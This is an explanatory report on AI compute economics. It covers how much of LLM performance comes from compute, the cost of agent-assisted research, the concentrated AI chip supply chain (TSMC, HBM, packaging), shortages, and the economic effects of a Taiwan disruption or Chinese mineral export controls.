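Companies might also lead because of methods they keep secret. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure this in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, using training compute estimates and MMLU-Pro scores for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

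They fitted an equation of this form:

transformed score = constant + β × log(compute) + period + company + remainder

The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where gains are harder to see. The period term is the same for every model released at about the same time, so it captures progress that all developers share. The company term, or "secret sauce", captures how much better or worse one developer's models do than their compute and release date would predict. The remainder covers anything specific to one model, such as fine-tuning for a particular purpose.

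They then divided the differences in scores among these terms. Because the terms overlap (big companies also have more compute), they used Shapley decomposition, which averages what each term adds over every possible order of adding them.

| Share of the differences in scores | All 809 models | 122 models from ten major developers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 32% | 45% |
| Shared progress and company methods together | 21% | 19% |
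| Peculiar to the model | 47% | 36% |

Shared progress alone accounts for 3 to 10%, depending on the set of models. For company methods, the paper gives 14 to 18% in its introduction and 14 to 34% in its results. The higher figures probably come from dividing the major developers' models into large and small ones.

Compute matters much more at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model at the start of their study period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The score rose from about 30% to 85%, or by 2.5 units on the transformed scale. More compute added 2.9 units, shared progress added 0.7 and company methods added 0.3, while something specific to GPT-4.5 subtracted 1.3. They calculated that compute explained 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's.

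OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute, so this comparison relies on an outside estimate from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If that estimate is too high, it could explain the large negative remainder. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much compute as estimated, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 units to about 2.1 but would still be the largest. Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without any of the website's estimates, and compute remained the main driver.

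By the study's estimates, Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of each unit of compute as small developers did, OpenAI about ten times and Anthropic about nine, though the OpenAI and Anthropic figures are not statistically distinguishable from no advantage. The equation also leaves out the compute behind any larger "teacher" model whose answers a company used for training, so a company that relied on one looks more efficient than it was. The study is therefore better evidence that some companies are good at making small models with little compute than that the leading ones have a secret that keeps them ahead. Among the major developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell by a factor of 50.

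The equation also assumes that a better method multiplies compute by the same factor at every scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that the main gains grow with scale, some of the gains the equation attributes to compute come from methods that only work well with a lot of it. Both studies found that a developer can't reach the frontier without large amounts of compute, but they are not independent. Thompson, who leads a research group at MIT, co-authored both, as well as the *Science* article and the compute-divide study.

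The models in the study are now fairly old, and Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering. Company methods may matter more for reasoning models, and developers publish little about how they train them.

### The cost of AI-assisted research

Researchers at AI companies now also use a lot of compute for their own work. They hand tasks such as writing code or monitoring a training run to agents, AI programs that carry out many steps on their own. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. In mid-August the figure was just over $600 (Fortune, 2026). The rise is consistent with Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's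 *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000 a year, about seven times the $87,000 that the average academic AI researcher earned in 2021. A university group of 20 people working in the same way would need $12 million a year for agents alone. OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price because it runs its own models, while a university would have to pay full price or use a cheaper model.

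It is less clear how much research this money buys. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, unaided. They completed 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models. These costs are too recent to explain why companies pulled ahead in the 2010s, but they make it more expensive for anyone else to catch up, and more so each month if the doubling continues.

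### DeepSeek and open-weight models

The Chinese company DeepSeek has a reputation for matching its rivals with much less compute. If clever methods can make up for a lack of chips, perhaps universities could compete the same way.

Mertens and colleagues' estimates don't support DeepSeek's reputation for efficiency. They put DeepSeek at 2.3 times the efficiency of small developers, while their results imply about five times for Meta and six for Google. The DeepSeek figure is imprecise and excludes reasoning models, which made the company famous in early 2025. Even if DeepSeek is far more efficient than this, it has its own cluster and a large engineering staff. Its success is therefore evidence that a second tier of companies can keep up, but it is little evidence about whether universities can.

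Open-weight models are a better objection, because their users don't pay for the training. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) note in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that cheaper open-weight models have often matched expensive closed ones within a year. They ask whether developers on a small fixed budget will eventually catch up with those whose spending keeps growing, given that better chips and methods help both.

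Whether a small developer can catch up with the leader depends on how one measures performance. On a test with a maximum score, the small developer always catches up eventually, because the leader runs out of room to improve. On a measure without a maximum, the gap usually lasts. It closes only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which barely grows at all. Squaring compute, say from 10¹² to 10²⁴ operations, raises that quantity by only about 0.7.

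The gap between two models can shrink by one measure and grow by another. Suppose a cheap model gets 4% of answers wrong and an expensive one 1%, and a few years later the figures are 0.4% and 0.05%. The difference in test scores has shrunk from 3 percentage points to 0.35, but the cheap model now makes eight times as many mistakes as the expensive one, up from four times. Someone who wants help with homework would notice less difference between the models than before, while someone who needs an agent to complete a thousand steps without an error would notice more.

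Fogelson and colleagues assume that better methods help small and large developers equally. But Gundlach's study, which shares several authors with theirs, found that the most important methods help large developers more, so small developers may catch up more slowly than this theory predicts.

Open-weight models also leave universities dependent on companies. After Google released its language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers that studied or used BERT and related models rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021. This research was useful, and most universities could afford it. But Google had decided what kind of model they would study, and a company can choose not to release its next model.

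### Public computing

Governments can also buy compute and lend it to researchers. In the United States, a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource in 2023, with $2.6 billion over six years. Britain has planned its own AI Research Resource. Canada has had a national platform for years, but academic demand for its GPUs grew 25-fold from 2013, and the platform has recently met only about 20% of it. China's government has probably done the most. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Chinese research organisations built a notable share of the large models developed outside industry, and they describe the state's support for one of these organisations, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, as unrivalled.

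The Western programmes are much smaller than what companies spend. The American proposal is for about $433 million a year. Gartner puts 2025 sales of AI processors at over $200 billion, more than 450 times as much, and that excludes buildings, electricity and staff. If people used AI agents at the rate of OpenAI's median researcher in late 2026, $433 million would pay for the agents of about 720 people, with nothing left for training models. The European Union's entire AI budget for 2021, $1.2 billion, would cover about 2,000 people.

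The US government chose to subsidise chip production and left most of the buying to companies. The manufacturing subsidies in the CHIPS and Science Act were 15 times what the task force wanted for research computing, so lack of money does not fully explain why companies overtook universities and governments.

A few hundred million dollars a year could still fund a lot of research if none of it went toward building a frontier model. Barnett's catalogue suggests that many useful methods take only a handful of chips to develop. Besiroglu and colleagues would prioritize work that companies have little reason to do, such as examining how large models reach their answers, testing their safety, and building models for neglected diseases or languages with few speakers. Some of that work also requires access to the companies' closed models, which a public cluster can't provide.

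## Which components do the leading AI developers share, and who makes them?

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design competing AI chips, but TSMC manufactures the processors for all four and does nearly all of the advanced packaging. All four also use high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A developer that switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's therefore keeps the most important suppliers. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said in October 2026 that almost every AI company was working with TSMC, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). The main exception is Huawei, which now relies mostly on the Chinese foundry SMIC.

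### One chip's route to a data centre

The B300 made up 63% of the AI chips Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2025. It joins two large processor dies to eight stacks of memory. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, uses a newer manufacturing process but depends on the same companies as the B300.

| Step | Main suppliers | Approximate share | Time to replace a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia (US) | Over 80% of data-centre GPUs | Probably a year or more, mainly to rewrite software |
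| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (US-based, German-owned) | About three-quarters together | Probably one chip generation |
| Blank wafers | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO (Japan), GlobalWafers (Taiwan), Siltronic (Germany), SK Siltron (South Korea) | Over 80% together | Probably months |
| Light-sensitive coatings | JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm (Japan) | A large majority together | Probably a year or more |
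| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands), with optics from Zeiss (Germany) | 100% | No replacement exists |
| Processor manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% of the most advanced capacity | About five years |
| HBM | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Nearly 100% together | About 18 months in one case |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Nearly all for high-end AI chips | At least seven to nine months for the machines alone |
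| Substrate | Ibiden (Japan), Unimicron (Taiwan); insulating film from Ajinomoto (Japan) | Over 90% of the film | Probably a year or more |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron (Taiwan) | Most of Nvidia's servers | Probably months |

The figure for Nvidia's share comes from *Concentration risks in the global AI supply chain* (2026), a report by the credit insurer Atradius, and the figure for TSMC's comes from Epoch AI. Most of the other shares are rough industry figures. Suppliers rarely publish how long it would take to replace them, so the times marked "probably" are estimates.

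Nvidia's engineers describe a chip in code, and design software turns the description into a layout for billions of transistors. The software also checks the layout against rules that TSMC supplies for each manufacturing process. Other foundries have different rules, so a designer that switches has to redo much of the layout and test it again.

TSMC prints the chip layout on wafers, which other companies slice from crystals of very pure silicon. Atradius reports that Germany, the United States and Japan lead in producing that silicon, while China dominates gallium and germanium production. Foundries usually buy wafers from several makers. The light-sensitive coatings used in printing are harder to replace because each formula has to suit the foundry's exact process.

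The finest patterns need EUV light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. ASML's machines produce it by firing a laser, made by the German company Trumpf, at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. Air and glass absorb the light, so it travels through a vacuum and bounces off extremely smooth mirrors made by Zeiss, another German company. ASML took about two decades to develop a machine reliable enough for factories. Samsung, Intel and the memory makers buy the same machines as TSMC, so switching to a rival foundry would not help much if ASML stopped delivering.

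Samsung and Intel also manufacture advanced processors for other companies. But Wei told analysts in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that switching foundries takes about five years, because the customer has to learn the new process and make test chips, then wait while the foundry adds capacity and increases output. Wei has an interest in making a move sound difficult, and a designer that already works with a second foundry could move faster. Nvidia used Samsung for most of its 2020 generation of gaming processors before going back to TSMC. However, TSMC makes the main AI chips for all four designers.

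Memory makers build HBM by stacking thin memory dies, twelve high in the B300, and connecting them with tiny vertical wires. Chip designers test each maker's stacks for speed, heat and reliability before accepting them. Samsung is the world's leading memory producer, but it reportedly needed about 18 months to get its twelve-layer stacks through Nvidia's tests. SK Hynix is Nvidia's main supplier, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Micron earned nearly $2 billion from HBM in the quarter to August 2025, about a fifth of the market as estimated in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. TSMC also makes the bottom layer of SK Hynix's newest stacks.

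TSMC then joins the processor and memory on a wired base called an interposer. If this step fails, both are lost. Intel has a competing method, EMIB-T. Wei welcomed it in July 2026 because scarce packaging was limiting the growth of TSMC's customers and therefore their orders for processors. Wang (2026) reports in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* that outside packaging firms are expanding too. New packaging machines take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

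The package sits on a substrate, which connects its very fine wiring to the coarser wiring of an ordinary circuit board. Most high-end substrates contain an insulating film from Ajinomoto, a Japanese food company. Foxconn and its competitors then assemble the finished chips, network equipment and cooling into servers. These firms have factories in several countries and offer similar services, so server assembly is probably among the easiest steps to move.

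Trade statistics make this chain look less concentrated than it is. Atradius found that the 15 largest exporters account for 85 to 90% of exports in each of three groups of AI-related goods, but these groups include laptops and network switches as well as AI chips. Hong Kong ranks among the top exporters of processors mainly because it re-exports chips made elsewhere. Country figures also don't show how often one company produces most of a country's output.

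### How much of each component AI chips use

No company publishes how much of the world's memory or packaging goes into AI chips, so Epoch AI's staff estimated this from public information. They used mostly company revenues to estimate how many chips Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon had sold each quarter. They added chips still in stock or in production, and chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but could not sell because of export controls. Then they multiplied these counts by the amount of each component in a chip, allowed for faulty parts, and divided by the estimated world supply.

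For processors, the first part of the calculation is:

wafers used = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share of dies that work × share of packages that work)

Suppose a wafer holds the dies for 30 chips, 70% of the dies work, and 95% of the packaged chips work. Making one million working chips would then take 1,000,000 ÷ (30 × 0.7 × 0.95), or about 50,000 wafers.

World supply was harder to estimate. For processors, the staff divided TSMC's revenue from each process by a likely price per wafer, about $20,000 at 3 nanometres, and assumed that TSMC has 85 to 95% of world capacity. TSMC does not disclose its packaging capacity, so they used analysts' figures for the end of each year and assumed steady growth in between. For HBM, they relied mainly on Micron's estimates of the market's total value, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

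| Share of world supply in 2025 | HBM, by value | CoWoS packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 69% | 59% |
| Google | 8% | 13% |
| AMD | 7% | 9% |
| Amazon | 6% | about 7% |
| All four | about 90% | about 87% |

The four designers used only about 10% of the world's advanced processor wafers, because phones, PCs and network equipment need them too. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than all four designers used for AI chips. Nvidia's share of HBM rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, by far the largest change. Amazon's packaging share is the total minus the other three designers' shares.

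Epoch AI ran the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible prices, yields and delays. In about 5% of the runs, the four designers used more HBM in 2025 than the world produced, so the estimate of 90% could be somewhat too high. Almost no runs had this problem for packaging. The annual figures are more reliable than the quarterly ones, which depend heavily on when Nvidia used the parts in its unsold stock.

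Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. The research firm TrendForce puts Nvidia's share of HBM at 68%, and the bank JP Morgan's figure for Nvidia's packaging in 2024 is within 3% of Epoch AI's. JP Morgan's estimate of packaging for Google's chips in 2025 is about 19% higher than Epoch AI's, but it may include chips that Google's partner Broadcom designed for other customers. These comparisons are not fully independent. For instance, the industry website SemiWiki supplied some of the capacity figures used in Epoch AI's model and some of the shares that Epoch AI later checked the model against.

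Epoch AI's pages give several different packaging shares because they cover different periods:

- The 87% is for calendar year 2025.
- The 80 to 85% in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes the period from about April 2025, after TSMC had expanded.
- A third page's figure, over 90%, is for chips sold in 2025. TSMC packaged these about eight weeks before their sale, from roughly November 2024 to early November 2025, so the period includes more of the months when packaging was scarcest.

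Weighting the quarterly shares by TSMC's capacity gives about 89% for that earlier period, so the change of dates explains part of the gap. Different assumptions about unsold stock probably explain the rest. The share of processor wafers also varies, from 10% to 12%, partly because Epoch AI made different timing assumptions on two pages. On one, it assumed that TSMC makes a processor 16 weeks before the chip ships, and on the other, that TSMC finishes the wafer 10 weeks before.

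These delays also affect how quickly customers would notice a stoppage. If TSMC stopped finishing wafers today, its customers could probably keep shipping AI chips for two or three months. The ten-week delay could be anywhere from eight to 14 weeks. Memory and packaging each come about eight weeks before sale, with a range of eight to 16 weeks for memory and six to ten for packaging.

### From a packaging shortage to a memory shortage

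Packaging limited the production of AI chips in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory did so by the end of 2025.

| Share used by the four designers | CoWoS packaging | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| January to March 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| October to December 2025 | 84% | 97% |

TSMC raised its packaging capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to 66,000 during 2025. Each new chip also needed much more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, the later H200 has 141 and the B300 has 288. Chinese companies bought large amounts of HBM before US export controls took effect at the end of 2024, including an estimated seven million stacks from Samsung that December. After that, most of the supply went to the American designers.

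Some of the 16% of packaging capacity that appeared unused at the end of 2025 went to chips from designers that Epoch AI does not track, such as Meta and Microsoft, and some reflects errors in the estimates.

The designers' spending on components more than doubled in a year, and memory accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase.

| Spending by the four designers, in billions of dollars | 2024 | 2025 |
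|---|---|---|
| HBM | 12.1 | 31.5 |
| Packaging | 4.0 | 8.3 |
| Processors | 3.1 | 7.0 |
| Other parts of the chip | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Total | 22.0 | 52.1 |

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of the cost rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. If only the cost of memory is uncertain, the ranges are 48 to 56% and 60 to 67%, which do not overlap. If every component's cost is off by as much as possible in the least favourable direction, the ranges widen to 42 to 62% and 54 to 73%, and overlap. An increase is still much more likely, because the amount of memory per chip is public and has grown a lot.

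Components are cheap compared with what the finished chips sell for. Gartner's figure for 2025 sales of AI processors is about four times what the four designers spent on components, though it probably covers a somewhat wider range of chips. Designers can therefore pay much more for a scarce part and still make money. When processors were in short supply, designers could outbid phone and PC makers for capacity, because AI used only a tenth of it. Outbidding doesn't work for HBM or packaging, because almost all the other bidders also make AI chips.

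*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC's 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and packaging capacity all fell short of demand in September 2026, with Nvidia and Apple taking the most. AI chips are moving to the 3-nanometre process, so their designers now compete more directly with Apple for it. TSMC is adding another 3-nanometre factory in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, but *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that large-scale production there will start only in the first half of 2028.

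TSMC expects supply to be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026 (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). Chipmaking machines are also scarce, although in July TSMC had foreseen no bottleneck in its expansion plans. Packaging capacity might grow fastest. Epoch AI's model assumes about 100,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026, while Chen reports industry talk of at least 200,000 in 2027.

The memory shortage may last longer. SK Hynix expects it to continue through 2030 and has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity under long-term contracts (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Its chief executive had predicted in July that 2027 would be the worst year (Roach, 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). All three HBM makers prioritize AI memory over ordinary memory, so phones, PCs and game consoles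 are getting more expensive too. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the EUV machines.

SK Hynix benefits when customers believe that the shortage will last, because they sign long contracts at high prices. Its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 was about 80% of its revenue. But Gartner's *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle* (Masters, 2026) also forecasts tight supplies of DRAM, the type of memory used in HBM, through 2030, with little relief from new factories before 2028. SK Hynix's shares, however, lost just over half their value between mid-year and late October, partly because investors feared that spending on AI would slow. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility of too much capacity later.

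A shortage through 2027 looks likely whatever happens to prices. *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, by the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports that a new factory takes at least two years to build and equip, so one begun now would not produce anything before late 2028. The forecasts for 2030 depend much more on whether AI companies keep spending.

### Why there are so few suppliers

The cost of factories keeps most companies out. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. In July it announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which Wei said would probably pay for four or more factories, including packaging plants. That is up to $25 billion each, compared with RAND's 1988 figure of $200 million for a first-rate memory plant. A new process also takes five to seven years to develop and bring to mass production. A company has to spend most of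 this money before it knows whether its process will work well or customers will want it.

Companies that produce more chips see more faulty ones, so they find the causes sooner and waste fewer wafers. Epoch AI assumes that between 50% and 85% of the dies on an advanced wafer usually work, with larger dies at the lower end. For dies of the same size, a foundry at 50% would have to process 1.7 times as many wafers as one at 85% to deliver the same number of working chips.

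The older estimate was that each doubling of total output cut costs by 20 to 30%. If TSMC has made nine times as many advanced chips as all its competitors together, it is a little over three doublings ahead. At 25% per doubling, its costs would be about 60% lower. This probably overstates the advantage for today's chips, since the estimate comes from much simpler ones and competitors can learn from shared suppliers and former TSMC employees. But it shows why a new foundry might lose money for years even if it bought the same machines.

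Specialisation strengthens these effects. TSMC sells no chips of its own, so Nvidia and AMD can both show it their designs without helping a competitor. Samsung and Intel do sell their own chips, which makes some customers more cautious. Serving rivals gives TSMC the volume to pay for its next factory, and its customers tell it years ahead what they plan to make. ASML and Zeiss are in a similar position, since every maker of advanced chips needs EUV machines and none would find it worthwhile to develop its own.

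Memory production became concentrated in a different way. Ordinary memory chips from different makers are close substitutes, so prices collapse when companies build too many factories. Weaker firms went bankrupt or were bought by stronger ones. Japan's Elpida filed for bankruptcy in 2012, and Micron bought it the following year. These price collapses help explain why the surviving firms have been slow to expand.

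Government support also mattered. Taiwan's government was TSMC's largest investor when the company started in 1987. But public money alone has not produced another company like TSMC, and Wei argues that technology, manufacturing skill and customers' trust matter more than subsidies.

### Why competing designers don't provide independent supply

Suppose three AI developers each face a 10% chance of losing their chip supplier in a given year. If they have separate suppliers that fail independently, the chance that all three lose supply is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If they share one supplier, that chance is 10%. These numbers are only an illustration, as nobody knows the real chances.

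| In one year | Three separate suppliers | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| All three developers lose supply | 0.1% | 10% |
| At least one developer loses supply | 27.1% | 10% |
| Average number of developers that lose supply | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each developer faces the same 10% risk in both cases, so it has little reason of its own to avoid a supplier that its competitors use. It may even prefer to share one, because it won't fall behind if everybody stops at once. But for a government that needs at least one working developer, the shared supplier makes a complete loss 100 times as likely.

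Suppliers that are separate companies can still fail together. Suppose that 2 percentage points of each supplier's 10% risk come from an event that would stop all three, such as a war or the loss of a shared machine supplier. The chance of losing all three is then about 2.1%, roughly 20 times as high as if their failures were independent. A second foundry that uses ASML machines, or a second memory maker in South Korea, would therefore reduce the risk by less than a fully independent supplier would.

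Google designs its TPUs with the American company Broadcom. Amazon's Annapurna Labs designs the Trainium chips with help from firms such as Marvell, which is American, and Alchip, which is Taiwanese. These arrangements protect Google and Amazon from Nvidia's prices and from delays or faults in its designs, but not if TSMC stops production, because TSMC makes the processors for all of these chips and packages them with HBM from the same three suppliers. Anthropic uses Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, so it has more choice of designers than most developers, but if TSMC stopped production it would lose new supplies of all three at about the same time.

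The designers also compete for the same capacity. Chen reports that TSMC recently gave Annapurna more 3-nanometre capacity after Amazon expanded its chip plans. Because the factories were already full, another customer presumably got less. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia and other AI chipmakers as short of the same processes and packaging. In a shortage, more competing designs can change who gets chips without increasing the total supply.

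Having three HBM suppliers makes the supply safer only if they have spare capacity to replace one another. If Micron stopped delivering, the market would lose roughly a fifth of its HBM, based on 2025 market shares, and SK Hynix and Samsung could not make up the difference while they were sold out.

Even a new factory may not give chip designers a new supplier. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chip manufacturing project called Terafab, and TSMC is in talks about using its capacity. Wei told analysts in October that various forms of cooperation were possible, but that TSMC would have to run the factory.

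## What happens when supplies are cut off?

When deliveries of AI chips stop, the chips already in data centres keep working, so developers' computing capacity stops growing before it shrinks. A car factory, by contrast, uses up parts every day and closes when they run out. Recent cuts in supplies of Chinese minerals, simple car chips and Qatari helium stopped several car plants, but there are no reports of them stopping a leading chip factory.

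### Chips in use and chips on order

Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, meaning that all AI chips together could do the work of 17.1 million of Nvidia's H100s. Capacity has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022, and at that rate it would reach about 56 million in another year (17.1 × 3.3). If deliveries stopped and no chips wore out, it would stay at 17.1 million, 70% less than developers would otherwise have had.

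The 56 million figure may be somewhat high. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. If the stock grew 3.3 times in the year it reached 17.1 million, it gained about 12 million that year. If the next year's sales are 2.5 times as large, they will add 30 million and bring the stock to 47 million.

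A stoppage at TSMC would also take time to reach data centres. The two or three months' worth of chips already in the pipeline would raise the stock to between 21 and 23 million H100-equivalents, and buyers would then need time to install the new chips. Assuming three months between sale and use, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 but only 16 million were running. Working capacity might therefore keep growing for five or six months after TSMC finished its last wafer.

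Chips eventually wear out. Epoch AI assumes that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. Because the stock of AI chips has grown 3.3-fold a year, only about 9% of it (1 ÷ 3.3²) is more than two years old.

| Years after deliveries stop | Still working, if chips last three years | Still working, if chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 | 70% | 99% |
| 3 | None | 97% |
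| 4 | None | 91% |
| 5 | None | 70% |

In practice, chips fail at different ages. Owners would presumably also run them for longer if they couldn't replace them, since one reason to retire a chip today is that a newer one does more computation for the same electricity.

Some developers could keep growing for a while by taking compute from others. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If they rented all the rest, they could quadruple their compute, which is about one year's growth at the pace of frontier training runs. But Google and Meta own a lot of the rest and would want to keep it. Rental prices would rise, and universities and small companies would probably lose access first.

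### Earthquake, blockade and war in Taiwan

TSMC does most of its advanced manufacturing and packaging in Taiwan, so a long stoppage there would cut off nearly all new supplies of the leading AI chips.

Earthquakes have stopped Taiwan's chip factories several times, but only briefly. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment working again within ten hours and estimated its losses at about NT$3 billion (roughly $90 million). A smaller earthquake closer to its Tainan factories in January 2025 cost it NT$5.3 billion. In 1999, a far deadlier earthquake cut power to the factories in Hsinchu for several days, and memory prices jumped. A strong earthquake directly beneath a major factory could do much more damage. Even if the building survived, a factory that lost its unfinished wafers would have nothing to deliver for months, because an advanced wafer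 takes about three months to make.

A blockade could cut off the fuel that powers Taiwan's chip factories without damaging the factories themselves. Taiwan imports more than 95% of its energy. In 2025 it got nearly half its electricity from natural gas, but its rules required only about 11 days' worth of gas in reserve. To stop chip exports, China would also have to stop aircraft, because chips are light and valuable enough to fly out. China could also choose a milder measure, such as inspecting ships and turning some back, which it could ease or tighten as it liked.

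War could destroy factories, drive away the engineers who run them and end foreign suppliers' support for the machines. Its effects could last much longer than a blockade's, because rebuilding would take years after the fighting stopped.

Published estimates of the losses differ mainly in how much they include besides chips. In 2021 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that if every Taiwanese foundry stopped for a year and nothing else were disrupted, makers of electronic devices would lose $490 billion in revenue. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated in 2022 that a blockade of Taiwan would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, not counting sanctions, military responses and most knock-on effects.

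In 2024, Bloomberg Economics, the news company's research arm, modeled a much broader disruption. It assumed that the world lost all of Taiwan's chips, that trade between China and the US alliance was severely disrupted, and that financial markets took a shock. In its war scenario, the United States joins the fighting.

| Loss of output in the first year, according to Bloomberg Economics | Blockade | War |
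|---|---|---|
| World | 5% | About 10%, or $10 trillion |
| Taiwan | 12% | 40% |
| China | 9% | 17% |
| United States | 3% | 7% |

Most of the $10 trillion figure depends on guesses about sanctions, shipping and investors, and there is no comparable war to base a model on. The gap between it and the $490 billion figure therefore has little to do with chips. The narrower estimate is probably too low today because it predates the AI boom. None of the three estimates includes the cost of delayed AI research.

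Other factories could replace less of the lost supply than their capacity suggests. The four main AI chip designers used only about a tenth of the world's most advanced wafers in 2025, which is roughly what TSMC's rivals can make. Samsung and Intel could therefore have made nearly all of that year's AI processors if governments had given them priority over phone and PC chips. But Nvidia and the others would first have to redo their designs, and there would still be hardly any capacity to package the chips. South Korea would keep making high-bandwidth memory, but there would be few processors to attach it to. The 2021 study estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries would cost $350 billion and take at least three years, and chip factories have become more expensive since then.

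### China's mineral controls

China began by restricting gallium and germanium, which exporters have needed a licence to send abroad since August 2023. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). Gallium is used in power electronics, radar and some of the lasers that carry data between servers, while germanium is used in optical fibre and infrared lenses. An AI processor is mostly silicon, so a shortage would affect the equipment around it more than the processor itself.

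In December 2024, China retaliated against wider US chip controls by banning sales to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials such as synthetic diamond. The same notice banned exports to the US military of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The damage seems to have been modest. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a complete ban on gallium and germanium would cost the American economy about $3.4 billion, or 0.01% of its output. Buyers also found ways around the ban. Reuters reported in July 2025 that American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico had jumped, apparently because traders were sending Chinese metal through those countries.

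The rare earth controls did more damage. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven of these metals. They include dysprosium and terbium, which help the magnets in electric motors, wind turbines and missiles keep their strength when hot. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, and its officials were slow to approve applications. Within about two months, Ford had closed a Chicago plant for a week, Suzuki had stopped making its Swift in Japan, and several European parts makers had shut production lines.

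On 9 October 2025 China extended its controls to goods made in other countries. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, would require foreign companies to get a Chinese licence to export certain items if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of the items' value. These items included permanent magnets and sputtering targets, the blocks of material from which chip factories deposit thin films on wafers. Items made abroad with Chinese rare earth technology also needed a licence.

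Advanced chips got special treatment. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*, a law firm's guide, explains that officials would judge applications case by case if the goods were for:

- processors at 14 nanometres or below, or memory with 256 or more layers;
- the equipment and materials used to make these chips;
- AI research with potential military uses.

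The layer count describes flash storage, not high-bandwidth memory, but every current AI processor falls under the 14-nanometre threshold. Case-by-case review might have let most applications through, but it would still have given Beijing a say over supplies to TSMC, Samsung and Intel. Beijing would normally have refused applications for foreign military users. Applicants would also have had to disclose who was using which supplies, which is close to what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect.

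China had never applied its export controls to trade between two other countries, though the United States has done so for decades. Nobody knows how well this would have worked. Beijing has no inspectors in foreign factories and would have had to rely mostly on companies' fear of losing future supplies. The part covering foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December, but China suspended it on 7 November after Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. The suspension was originally set to end on 10 November 2026, according to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025).

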